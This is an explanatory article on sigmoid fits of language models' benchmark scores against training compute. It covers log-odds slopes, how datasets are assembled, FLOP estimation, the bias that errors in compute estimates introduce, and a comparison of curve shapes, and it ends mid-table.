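# Predicting benchmark scores from training compute: sigmoid fits across many language models

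## What a fit of benchmark scores against training compute is

A fit of benchmark scores against training compute is a curve that relates language models' scores on a test to the amount of computation used to train them. Researchers plot many models as points, with compute on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, and find the curve that lies closest to the points. They can use it to estimate the score a model would typically get for a given amount of compute, and to see which models score well above or below the curve.

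A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. For example, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and MATH Level 5 has the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. The score is usually the share of questions that a model gets right, so it must lie between 0% and 100%, and these limits largely determine the shape of the fitted curve.

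Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, calculates 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

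That figure covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. Developers usually train it further, to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems, which produces a post-trained model. This further training also uses compute, but few developers publish how much, so studies of this kind nearly always assign a post-trained model the compute figure of its base model.

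### Why compute goes on a log scale

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as the model at the 5th. If compute were plotted on an ordinary axis, most of the models' dots would be crowded near the left edge. On a log scale, each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, usually ten, so 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are equally spaced.

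The returns to compute also come in multiples. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, follows a power law in compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the law as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in C shrinks the gap above the floor by the same proportion. Because α is small for language models, that proportion is small as well: with α = 0.05, a value picked for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the gap. The text also warns that different experimental regimes can have different slopes, and it treats the law as a local description of data, not as a theorem.

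### The sigmoid and its slope

Loss has no upper limit to worry about, but a score does. The standard choice for scores is therefore a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor to a ceiling:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·log10 C)))

The constant b sets how steeply the curve rises, and a sets where along the compute axis it rises. The value of a means little without b, because the score passes 50% where log10 C equals −a/b. For example, a curve with b = 0.79 that reaches 50% at 10^25 FLOP has a = −19.75. For a given b, a higher a shifts the curve left, so models reach each score with less compute.

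The formula looks simpler after a change of scale. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), so a score of 30% has odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and for a sigmoid it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·log10 C

This is a straight line. Its slope, b, is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in training compute. Ordinary linear regression can estimate b.

Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.79 for MMLU-Pro after adjusting for release period and developer, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds. A model that scores 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Ten times the compute raises them to −0.06, a score of about 49%, and another tenfold increase raises them to 0.73, a score of about 67.5%. For a model that already scores 90%, the same gain in log-odds raises the score only to about 95%.

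| Starting score | Starting log-odds | Score with 10 times the compute | Score with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 48.6% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 68.8% | 82.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 95.2% | 97.8% |

The gain in points is largest around the middle of the curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly b/4, or just under 20 points here. A flat stretch at either end is little evidence of whether compute has stopped helping, because a model that moves from 2% to 4.3% has made the same progress in log-odds as one that moves from 50% to 68.8%.

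A straight line in log-odds means that the odds are proportional to a power of compute. With b = 0.79, the exponent is 0.79/ln 10, or about 0.34. Near the top of the curve, the odds are almost equal to one divided by the error rate, so the error rate falls as a power law in compute, just as the gap in the loss does.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores should follow an S-shaped curve as models become more capable. If a benchmark is far too hard for a group of models, all of them score near 0%, and if it is far too easy, all of them score near 100%. In both cases, the scores hide differences in ability. In between, scores rise roughly in line with ability, and the researchers expect the transitions to be fairly smooth. The sigmoid is the simplest S-shaped curve to fit, but it needs an adjustment for multiple-choice tests, where guessing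 among four options already earns 25%.

### Residuals and R²

No real set of models falls exactly on the curve. A model's residual is its actual score minus the score the curve gives for its compute. If the curve gives 49% and the model scores 60%, the residual is 11 percentage points. Researchers who work in log-odds measure the residual on that scale instead.

R² summarizes the residuals as one number, the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for. If the scores of a group of models typically lie 20 points from the group's average but only 10 points from the fitted curve, the squared distances are 400 and 100. The fit therefore leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, and R² is 0.75. R² is 1 when every dot lies on the curve, and 0 when the fit predicts scores from compute no better than the group's average does.

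The residuals contain whatever variation in scores compute doesn't explain, including the effects of better training data, a better training recipe, extra training on the skill the benchmark tests, and errors in the compute estimate. In the data that Mertens and colleagues took from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face, 770 entries come from 211 base models. Models post-trained from the same base model have the same compute, so they form a vertical column of dots on the graph. A curve fitted against compute gives one score for the whole column, and no choice of curve can remove the spread within the column from the residuals.

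### Pooled fits and controlled scaling laws

A pooled fit draws one curve through the benchmark scores of models from many developers and years. It costs little because other people have already paid for the training. For a controlled scaling law, one team trains models of several sizes with the same recipe and measures the effect of the extra compute.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at Apple, described in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They did 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters, using the same architecture and training recipe throughout, and fitted an S-shaped curve (with a slightly different formula from the sigmoid) to the scores on twelve benchmarks. They then used runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error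 of about two points.

Because the recipe stays the same, a team like this can say that the extra training compute caused the higher score, but only for that recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that each family of models has its own coefficients on each benchmark, and that predictions from one family are valid only for the way its developer scales up models. Such experiments are also expensive. The largest runs in the Apple experiment used about a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, and most researchers cannot afford even that. Developers of open models usually release a family in only three to five sizes, which Ruan and colleagues consider too few for reliable predictions.

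A pooled fit includes many more models over a much wider range of compute, but it provides weaker evidence about cause. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and to come from richer developers with better data and more experienced staff. If ten times the compute alone adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and models with ten times the compute usually come out a year or two later with better methods that add another 0.3, the pooled slope will be 0.8. That slope gives a good forecast for a typical new model, provided that compute and methods keep rising together. But if a developer starts from a score of 30% and uses ten times the compute without improving anything else, the score will rise to 41%, not the 49% on the curve.

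The bias can also make the slope too shallow. Developers have learned to make small models that can do tasks that once required much larger ones, and these recent models raise the left end of the curve and flatten it. A pooled slope can therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of compute alone. A high R² doesn't rule out either error, because a fit can track the scores closely even when compute is a proxy for something else.

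To address this problem, Mertens and colleagues add release period and developer to the regression, so that the slope reflects differences in compute between models from the same period and developer. This helps with factors that vary with date or developer, but not with others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, explicitly do not claim that compute is the only driver of scores. They treat it as a practical coordinate for planning, and estimate the highest scores that post-trained models built with a given compute budget have reached so far.

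### How the method developed and who uses it

Lukas Finnveden made an early attempt in a 2020 blog post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He used the benchmark scores that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported for eight models of different sizes to predict the scores of larger ones. OpenAI had trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens, which was inefficiently many for the small ones, so model size was a poor guide to what a well-planned training run with the same compute could achieve. He therefore plotted the scores against the logarithm of the loss and used the OpenAI scaling laws to convert loss into FLOP. He fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, and thought the sigmoids gave a more sensible median guess. But he cautioned that when the data are noisy, it is hard to tell where an S-curve will bend until many points lie beyond the bend. Finnveden (2023) collects the post and two follow-ups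 that check the extrapolations against Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.

All eight of those models came from one developer. Ruan and colleagues studied a wider range of public models, with 77 base models from 21 families, and allowed the rate at which compute translates into ability to differ by family. The 2026 studies are much larger. Mertens and colleagues covered 809 models, and Zhang and colleagues assembled roughly 7,000 model versions, about 2,000 of which they tested themselves. Their sample runs from 2022 to 2026, covers six benchmarks, and compares base models with post-trained ones.

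Developers use similar fits to plan training runs. Krajewski and colleagues report that the GPT-4 team forecast a coding score by fitting a power law to smaller runs, using a thousandth of the compute. The Llama 3 team, they report, predicted an intermediate measure from FLOP, then used a sigmoid to predict benchmark scores from that measure. Both were controlled fits within one company. Zhang and colleagues offer a pooled fit for anyone with a fixed budget who wants to know what score to expect after post-training. Mertens and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are interested in the economic questions of how much of a leading firm's advantage comes from compute and how much from know-how, and whether firms or countries with less compute can keep up.

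In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues wanted to predict when AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, would reach levels of skill that society should prepare for. They tested six methods, including a sigmoid fit of scores against the logarithm of training compute. For their actual forecasts they had to use release dates, because the developers of most leading models no longer publish how much compute they use.

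## Collecting the scores and estimating each model's compute

A pooled fit needs a score and a compute figure for each model, and the two rarely come from the same source. Leaderboards publish scores for thousands of models, but not the number of tokens each one was trained on. Developers sometimes publish that number in a paper or on the model's web page, but they usually keep it secret for their best commercial models. So researchers have to match scores with compute figures themselves, and the choices they make in doing so can raise or lower the fitted slope.

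### How two teams built their datasets

The two largest datasets both start from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open models, ran submitted models through the same tests until it closed the leaderboard in March 2025. The leaderboard's later version used six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MATH Level 5, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), BBH (a mixed set of hard reasoning puzzles), MUSR (multi-step reasoning) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

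Mertens and colleagues downloaded scores, parameter counts and release dates for more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard. It lacked commercial models and several of the largest open ones, so they took MMLU-Pro scores for 87 more models from TIGER-Lab, which created the benchmark, and MATH Level 5 scores for 11 more from Epoch AI. The leaderboard also had no token counts, so they looked for them on the pages that developers post with their models and, where a page had no figure, in the release paper. They found counts for the 211 base models behind 770 of the leaderboard's entries. For 16 models they used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks language models.

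The final sample of 809 models leaves out most of the leaderboard, because fewer than one in five entries had a base model with a known token count. Developers who document their data may also train their models more carefully. If so, the sampled models will score higher for their compute than open models in general, and the curve will predict scores that are too high for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how high scores can go at a given level of compute, so they needed many post-trained versions of each base model. They used about 5,000 results from the two versions of the leaderboard. They also tested models released after it closed, using the same procedure, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They chose the models with the most "likes" on Hugging Face that the standard evaluation software could run, and added some late-2025 releases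 from well-known laboratories by hand. They call this second part of the data Proteus-2K.

The reported size of Proteus-2K varies. Zhang and colleagues give about 2,000 models in their abstract and 2,400 in their introduction, but their breakdown of newly tested models by base model adds up to 1,346. The dataset's Hugging Face listing has 2,450, apparently a count of rows, and a separate file of 565 for models on bases too new for the leaderboard. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Zhang and colleagues keep the round figures of 5,000 and 2,000. An unsigned rerun of the released code and data, *Prescriptive Scaling of LM Capabilities*, covers 3,663 models and reproduces the published estimates for 10^24 FLOP to within 0.0005. The main results therefore don't depend on the discrepancy, but anyone who reuses the data should count the rows first.

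### Making the scores comparable

A model's score on a benchmark can depend on how the tester asks the questions, and testers often include different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. A 0-shot prompt contains only the question, while a 5-shot prompt first gives five other questions with their answers. The examples matter most for base models, which have had no training in answering questions and pick up the expected format from the prompt.

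Hugging Face ran MMLU-Pro with five examples in the prompt. TIGER-Lab did the same for the models it tested, but also accepted scores that developers reported for their own models. For MATH Level 5, Hugging Face used four examples and Epoch AI used none. Mertens and colleagues accept this mismatch because they use MATH Level 5 only to check their main results.

The mismatch can bias the slope because the scores from Epoch AI belong to commercial models and the largest open ones, which are at the high-compute end of the graph. Suppose that testing without examples lowers a model's log-odds by 0.3, and that the models tested this way have 100 times the compute of the others. The fitted slope would then be too low by about 0.15 per tenfold increase in compute. With only 11 such models among 785, the effect here is probably small, but it would be serious in a dataset that took half its scores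 from each source. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by running one procedure on all the open models and fitting commercial models separately.

Guessing also distorts the scores. If random guessing earns a share g of the marks, the chance-corrected version of a score s is

(s − g) / (1 − g)

On a test with four options, g is 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 20% and a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. The correction also makes the slope steeper. Between these two scores, the raw log-odds rise by 0.92, from −0.41 to 0.51, while the corrected log-odds rise by 1.39, from −1.39 to 0, so a straight line fitted to the uncorrected log-odds would be about a third too shallow. The effect is smaller for MMLU-Pro, because most of its questions have ten options. Mertens and colleagues list Meta's Llama 2 70B at a corrected 30.2%, which corresponds to a raw score of about 37%.

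After the correction, a weak model that scores at or below the guessing rate by bad luck has a score of zero or less, which has no log-odds. Dropping these models keeps the weak models that were lucky and removes those that weren't, which raises the left end of the line. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the raw scores and let the curve have a floor above zero.

Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so part of its score comes from compute used while answering, which training compute figures don't include. It would therefore score higher than other models with the same training compute. When they put the ten back in, training compute explained the same share of the overall variation in scores but somewhat less of the progress at the top.

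Zhang and colleagues include reasoning models such as GPT-OSS, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, in Proteus-2K. They count only GPT-OSS's pretraining compute. This fits their question, since training a model to reason is one of the things a developer can do after pretraining. But it means the best scores at a given level of pretraining compute can rise over time even if the effect of pretraining compute stays the same.

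### Why thousands of rows are not thousands of points

The post-trained versions of a base model inherit much of its ability as well as its compute figure. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the average base model has between three and four entries. The data of Zhang and colleagues are much more concentrated. In their count of frequently used base models, 26 models account for 2,694 leaderboard entries. Meta's Llama-3-8B alone accounts for 633, nearly a quarter, and the five most popular account for 60%.

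If Llama-3-8B happened to have unusually good training data, most of its 633 versions would lie above the curve for that same reason. The ordinary formula for a standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies between samples, would treat them as 633 independent pieces of evidence that models with this much compute score well.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much evidence this costs. If every base model has m versions, and a share ρ of the variance in the residuals is common to versions of the same base, then the variance of the slope is

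1 + (m − 1)·ρ

times larger than the ordinary formula implies. For 770 entries on 211 base models, m is 3.65. If half of the residual variance is common, the factor is about 2.3, so the 770 entries carry as much information about the slope as 330 independent models would. With 26 base models and 100 versions of each, the factor is 50.5, and 2,600 rows are worth about 51. If the versions of a base model had identical residuals, the rows would be worth exactly as much as the base models, however many versions people uploaded.

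Mertens and colleagues deal with this by clustering their standard errors by developer. Both the ordinary and clustered methods multiply each model's residual by the distance of its log compute from the average (after adjustment for period and developer). The ordinary method squares these products and then adds them up. The clustered method adds up each developer's products first and then squares the sums. If ten models from one developer each have a product of 1, the ordinary method gives 10 and the clustered method gives 100. If the products have mixed signs, they largely cancel, and the clustered method adds little. So clustering increases the standard error only when a developer's models err in the same direction.

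Even with 809 models in the sample, the slope of 0.79 has a clustered standard error of 0.19, which implies a wide 95% range of roughly 0.41 to 1.17. Ten times the compute could then raise a model's score from 30% to anywhere between 39% and 58%.

Clustering by developer is more cautious than clustering by base model, since a company's different base models also share data and methods. But how much it helps depends on whom the researchers count as the developer of a post-trained model. They attribute only 122 of the 809 models to ten major developers, a group that includes Meta, Google and Alibaba's Qwen. Since much of the leaderboard consists of versions of these companies' base models, the researchers seem to credit a volunteer's version of Llama to the volunteer. If so, two people's versions of Llama-3-8B would fall into separate clusters despite their common origin, and the standard error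 would still be too small. The method also works badly with few clusters, so the standard errors for the major developers alone are less reliable than those for the full sample.

Clustering does not change the slope. A base model with 100 versions still has 100 times the weight of a base model with one. To prevent this, a researcher can average the versions of each base model into one row, or give every base model the same total weight. The extra versions do help with the upper-quantile curves of Zhang and colleagues, because it takes many attempts to see how high the versions of one base model can score. But they add no new compute values, and the curve is interpolated between the existing ones.

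### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

Training compute is usually estimated as C = 6·N·D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which adds up to 2·N·D over the whole run. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many operations, or another 4·N·D. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its total is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. D includes repeated tokens, so going through a collection of one trillion tokens twice gives a D of two trillion.

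For a post-trained model, Mertens and colleagues add the post-training tokens to the pretraining tokens when the developer reports them. Most developers don't, and for their models the estimate uses the pretraining tokens alone. For models with both figures, the totals with and without post-training usually differ only slightly, and the choice of total made no real difference to the regression.

The choice of which parameters to count matters more. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N should include only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and its developer reports 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6.0 × 10^25 with all of them, which is 18 times as much. Mertens and colleagues list the model at 10^25.8 FLOP,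 which matches the full count. If they counted all the parameters, they overestimated the model's compute by more than a factor of ten, which places it too far to the right and makes its developer look much less efficient than it was.

The formula can also miss compute used to train an earlier model that the final one was made from. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a corrected 15% on MMLU-Pro is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a parent model with 15 billion parameters and training the result on 94 billion tokens. Six times 4 billion times 94 billion is 2.3 × 10^21, so the figure appears to cover only that last step. Training the parent model had already used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, on 8 trillion tokens. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the compute needed for this score fell 50-fold after Google's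 Flan-UL2, the first model in their data to reach it, at 10^23.1 FLOP. If they counted the parent model, Minitron would have used more compute than Flan-UL2. The smaller figure is right only for a developer who already has the parent model.

### When the developer discloses neither number

Mertens and colleagues know of no source for the N and D of leading commercial models except the LifeArchitect estimates. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, but include them because the sample would otherwise lose some of the most important models. They repeated the analysis without the 16 models and found the same broad patterns.

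The measured growth in compute depends heavily on a few of these estimates. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute of the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period they study, from 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B to 10^27.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure is an outsider's estimate, about 100 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Without the LifeArchitect models, the best-scoring model is DeepSeek-V3, and the increase is about 80-fold using Mertens and colleagues' compute figure for that model, or fourfold if only its active parameters are counted.

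Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed a training run typically achieves, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when they run at 35% of their peak for 90 days. This method doesn't require the number of parameters or tokens, but a secretive developer may not disclose the chips or the dates either.

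If an outsider's guesses for N and D are each typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of 2.7. A subtler problem arises if the outsider guesses a model's size partly from how well it performs, because the compute estimate then depends on the score and the fit will look better than it is.

Zhang and colleagues call each base model's compute an estimate but don't explain how they made it. Among the commercial models in Epoch AI's data, they fit only those with known compute.

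### Scaled compute

Even an exact FLOP count can be a poor guide to what a model learned, because developers can divide the same compute differently between parameters and tokens. A small model trained on an enormous number of tokens learns less from each extra token than a larger model would. To compare such models, Pimpale and colleagues use scaled compute, the smallest amount of compute that could have reached the same loss. They credit this measure to a 2024 paper by David Owen.

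The calculation relies on a formula from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after the model they trained to test their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The second term is the loss that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss that comes from training on too few tokens. A, B, α and β are positive constants estimated from training runs.

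Let l be the loss above the floor, so l = A/N^α + B/D^β for the model's actual N and D. Computing l doesn't require the floor's value. The task is to find the N and D that give the same l with the smallest product.

Call the two terms p and q, so that p + q = l. Then N = (A/p)^(1/α) and D = (B/q)^(1/β), and the logarithm of their product is

ln(N·D) = (ln A)/α + (ln B)/β − (ln p)/α − (ln q)/β

The first two terms are fixed, so compute is lowest when (ln p)/α + (ln q)/β is highest. Moving a little of the loss from q to p raises the first part of this sum at a rate of 1/(αp) and lowers the second at a rate of 1/(βq). At the best point the two rates are equal, so αp = βq. Since p and q add up to l, this means p = lβ/(α+β) and q = lα/(α+β). Putting these back into the expressions for N and D gives

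N = [A(α+β) / (lβ)]^(1/α)

D = [B(α+β) / (lα)]^(1/β)

and scaled compute is six times their product. The exponents apply to the whole fraction, numerator included, because each fraction equals N^α or D^β.

The four examples below use illustrative round values, with α and β both 0.3 and A and B set so that the most compute-efficient recipe has 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Actual compute (FLOP) | Scaled compute (FLOP) | Scaled as a share of actual |
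|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 300 billion | 3,000 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 18% |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 24% |
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 64% |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 97% |

A model with about 520 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, could match the first model's loss using less than a fifth of the compute. The last row has the parameter and token counts of Llama 3.1-405B. Its correction is small because 39 tokens per parameter is close to the optimum.

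Using scaled compute instead of actual compute can change the slope considerably. Developers often train small models on far more tokens than the formula recommends, because small models are cheap to run. The correction lowers the compute value for these models and barely changes it for large ones. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of 53 in actual compute and 215 in scaled compute. The same difference in scores is therefore spread over a wider range of compute, and the slope between the two models falls by about a quarter.

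The correction requires separate values for N and D, so it can't be applied to a compute total estimated from the hardware. It also assumes that the constants from DeepMind's training runs hold for other developers' data and architectures, and that two models with the same loss will score equally well on a benchmark.

### What errors in compute do to the slope

Random errors in the scores move dots up or down and leave the slope right on average, but random errors in the compute estimates move dots sideways and make the slope too shallow.

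Let x be the true log10 of a model's compute, and suppose its log-odds are a + b·x plus noise. The researcher records x + e, where e is an error unrelated to x or to the noise. The slope from a linear regression is the covariance of the recorded compute with the log-odds, divided by the variance of the recorded compute. The error doesn't contribute to the covariance, which remains b·var(x). But it does add to the variance, so the regression gives

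b · var(x) / (var(x) + var(e))

Errors in the compute estimates spread the points horizontally, which flattens the fitted line. Models with the highest recorded compute include a disproportionate number of overestimates, so their scores tend to be too low for their recorded compute, and the reverse holds for models with the lowest. In a regression with compute as the only variable, R² shrinks by the same factor as the slope.

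The loss of slope depends on how large the errors are compared with the true spread of compute. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the 95th percentile of compute is 1,321 times the 5th, a gap of 3.12 decades (factors of ten). If log compute follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.95 decades. If the compute figures are typically off by a factor of three, or 0.48 decades, the fitted slope is 0.95²/(0.95² + 0.48²), or about 80%, of the true slope. The factor of three is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the typical error, but two independent twofold errors would nearly produce it. In a group of more similar models, with a standard deviation of 0.4 decades, the same errors would leave only 41% of the true slope.

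| Typical error in compute | Share of slope kept, spread of 0.95 decades | Share of slope kept, spread of 0.4 decades |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 91% | 64% |
| Factor of 3 | 80% | 41% |
| Factor of 10 | 47% | 14% |

The 80% is slightly too high, because the spread of 0.95 decades comes from the recorded figures, which already include the errors. If the errors are threefold, the true spread is about 0.82 decades, and the fit recovers 75% of the true slope. A fitted slope of 0.79 would then mean a true slope of about 1.05.

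Adding release period and developer to the regression flattens the slope further. These variables account for some of the real differences in compute but little of the random error, so the error makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. Splitting the sample by compute can have a similar effect. Among the major developers' models, Mertens and colleagues find a slope of 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. Outside estimates and mixture-of-experts models are concentrated in the second half, so errors in compute could explain part of the gap, as could real differences between large and small models.

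Errors in the compute estimates don't average out across models that share a base model. If the compute figure for Llama-3-8B is wrong, all 633 of its entries in Zhang and colleagues' data are wrong by the same amount.

Only some errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the curve shifts to the right but keeps its steepness. If the true values are scattered evenly around each estimate, the errors only add noise. Estimates based partly on the benchmark scores can even make the slope too steep.

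The flattened slope is the right one for forecasting the score of another model whose compute is equally uncertain, because the new compute estimate will contain the same kind of error. A developer planning a training run knows exactly how much compute it will use, so the true slope applies. If the developer's current model scores 30%, a true slope of 1.05 implies a score of 55% with ten times the compute, while the fitted slope gives 49%.

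## Choosing the curve and fitting it

Once each model has a score and a compute figure, a researcher has to choose a family of curves and a measure of fit. The family matters most outside the range of the data, where the prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape. The measure of fit affects how much each model influences the slope.

### Six candidate curves

In the formulas below, z is the log10 of training compute, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the basic sigmoid.

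| Curve | Formula for the score | Constants to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | c | 1 |
| Steps | a separate constant for each range of compute | 1 per range |
| Two-parameter sigmoid | σ(a + bz) | 2 |
| Four-parameter sigmoid | y0 + L·σ(a + bz) | 4 |
| Asymmetric sigmoid | σ(a + bz)^(1/v) | 3, or 2 if the researcher sets v |
| Monotone spline | σ(g(z)), where g is a flexible function that never falls | 1 per building block, plus 1 |

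The constant curve gives every model the same score regardless of compute, so it serves as a baseline. If another curve predicts no better, using compute in that curve has not improved the predictions.

To fit the step function, Zhang and colleagues sort the models by compute and divide them into bins with roughly equal numbers of models. They keep models with the same compute in the same bin and merge any bin that ends up too small with a neighbor. The step function doesn't assume a shape for the curve, so its predicted score can even fall as compute rises. However, it predicts the same score for every model in a bin, and it can't predict scores beyond the last bin.

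The two-parameter sigmoid always rises from 0% to 100%. The four-parameter version has an adjustable floor, y0, and ceiling, y0 + L. With y0 = 0.25 and L = 0.70, scores rise from 25% to 95%. If the researcher sets y0 to the guessing rate g and L to 1 − g, the curve is the same as a two-parameter sigmoid for chance-corrected scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate all four constants, requiring that the curve never fall and the ceiling not exceed 100%.

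Both sigmoids are symmetric, so scores level off near the ceiling the same way they rise from the floor. Real benchmarks needn't follow this pattern; for instance, if a test has many easy questions and a few extremely hard ones, scores will rise quickly at first and then slowly approach 100%. The asymmetric sigmoid allows for this by raising σ to the power 1/v, and v = 1 gives the ordinary sigmoid. Log-odds rise 1.43 times as fast near the floor as near the ceiling when v = 0.7, and 0.83 times as fast when v = 1.2.

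The monotone spline is the most flexible of the six. Zhang and colleagues build g as a weighted sum of functions that are each flat at first, rise over one stretch of the compute axis and then stay flat. The weights can't be negative, so g never falls as compute increases. Applying σ to g keeps the score between 0% and 100%. The log-odds follow a straight line in a sigmoid, but in the spline they can be steep in one stretch and almost level in the next.

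### Least squares on log-odds and on scores

A least-squares fit picks the constants that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For a two-parameter sigmoid, the researcher can measure the errors in log-odds or in score points.

Measured in log-odds, the quantity to minimize is the sum over all models of

(ln(p/(1 − p)) − a − bz)²

where p is a model's actual score. This is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution and makes it easy to add variables such as release period and developer. Mertens and colleagues use it for their main results. Measured in scores, the sum is of

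(p − σ(a + bz))²

This is non-linear least squares. The solution has no exact formula, so software starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Mertens and colleagues use this method to fit a curve to the raw MMLU-Pro data.

The two methods give very different weights to models near 0% and 100%. A sigmoid is almost flat there, so a small change d in log-odds moves the score p by only about d·p(1 − p). Squaring the errors makes the difference in weight larger.

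| Score | Change in log-odds if the score rises by one point | Weight of a small log-odds miss when fitting scores (50% = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.42 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 98% | 0.70 | 0.006 |

A one-point miss is about 0.42 in log-odds at a score of 2%, compared with 0.04 at 50%. A log-odds fit squares these misses, so the one at 2% counts about 100 times as much. A single weak model with a corrected score of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9 and can noticeably tilt the line. In a fit on the scores, the slope depends mostly on models between about 20% and 80%, which is a disadvantage on a hard benchmark, where few models may have reached that range. But a fit on the scores can use a score of exactly zero, which a log-odds fit has to drop.

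The log-odds fit uses the data most efficiently if models with the same compute differ by about the same amount in log-odds at every level, and the score fit does if they differ by about the same number of points. Neither is exactly right for the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions. On a test with 1,000 questions and ten answer options, a model with a true raw score of 11.8% has a true score of 2% after correction for guessing. Luck typically moves its corrected score to somewhere between 0.9% and 3.1%. That range is 1.26 wide in log-odds, equivalent to a 40-fold difference in compute at a slope of 0.79. Giving this model the same weight in the log-odds fit as one at 50% would let luck influence the slope.

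The log-odds fit estimates roughly the median score, while the score fit estimates the average. If the log-odds fit predicts 10% and models' log-odds scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of 1, the average score is about 13%, because the models above the curve exceed 10% by more than the models below it fall short.

### How the shapes compare on later models

A flexible curve will nearly always match the data it was fitted to, so Zhang and colleagues judged each curve shape by how well it predicted later models. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next, then averaged the results over the three pairs of periods and six benchmarks. Their curves describe the best models instead of the average ones, so they used a loss suited to a curve that 98% of models should fall below.

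| Curve | Loss on the same period (×10⁻³) | Loss on the next period (×10⁻³) | Average miss of the 98% target on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
| Steps | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| Monotone spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
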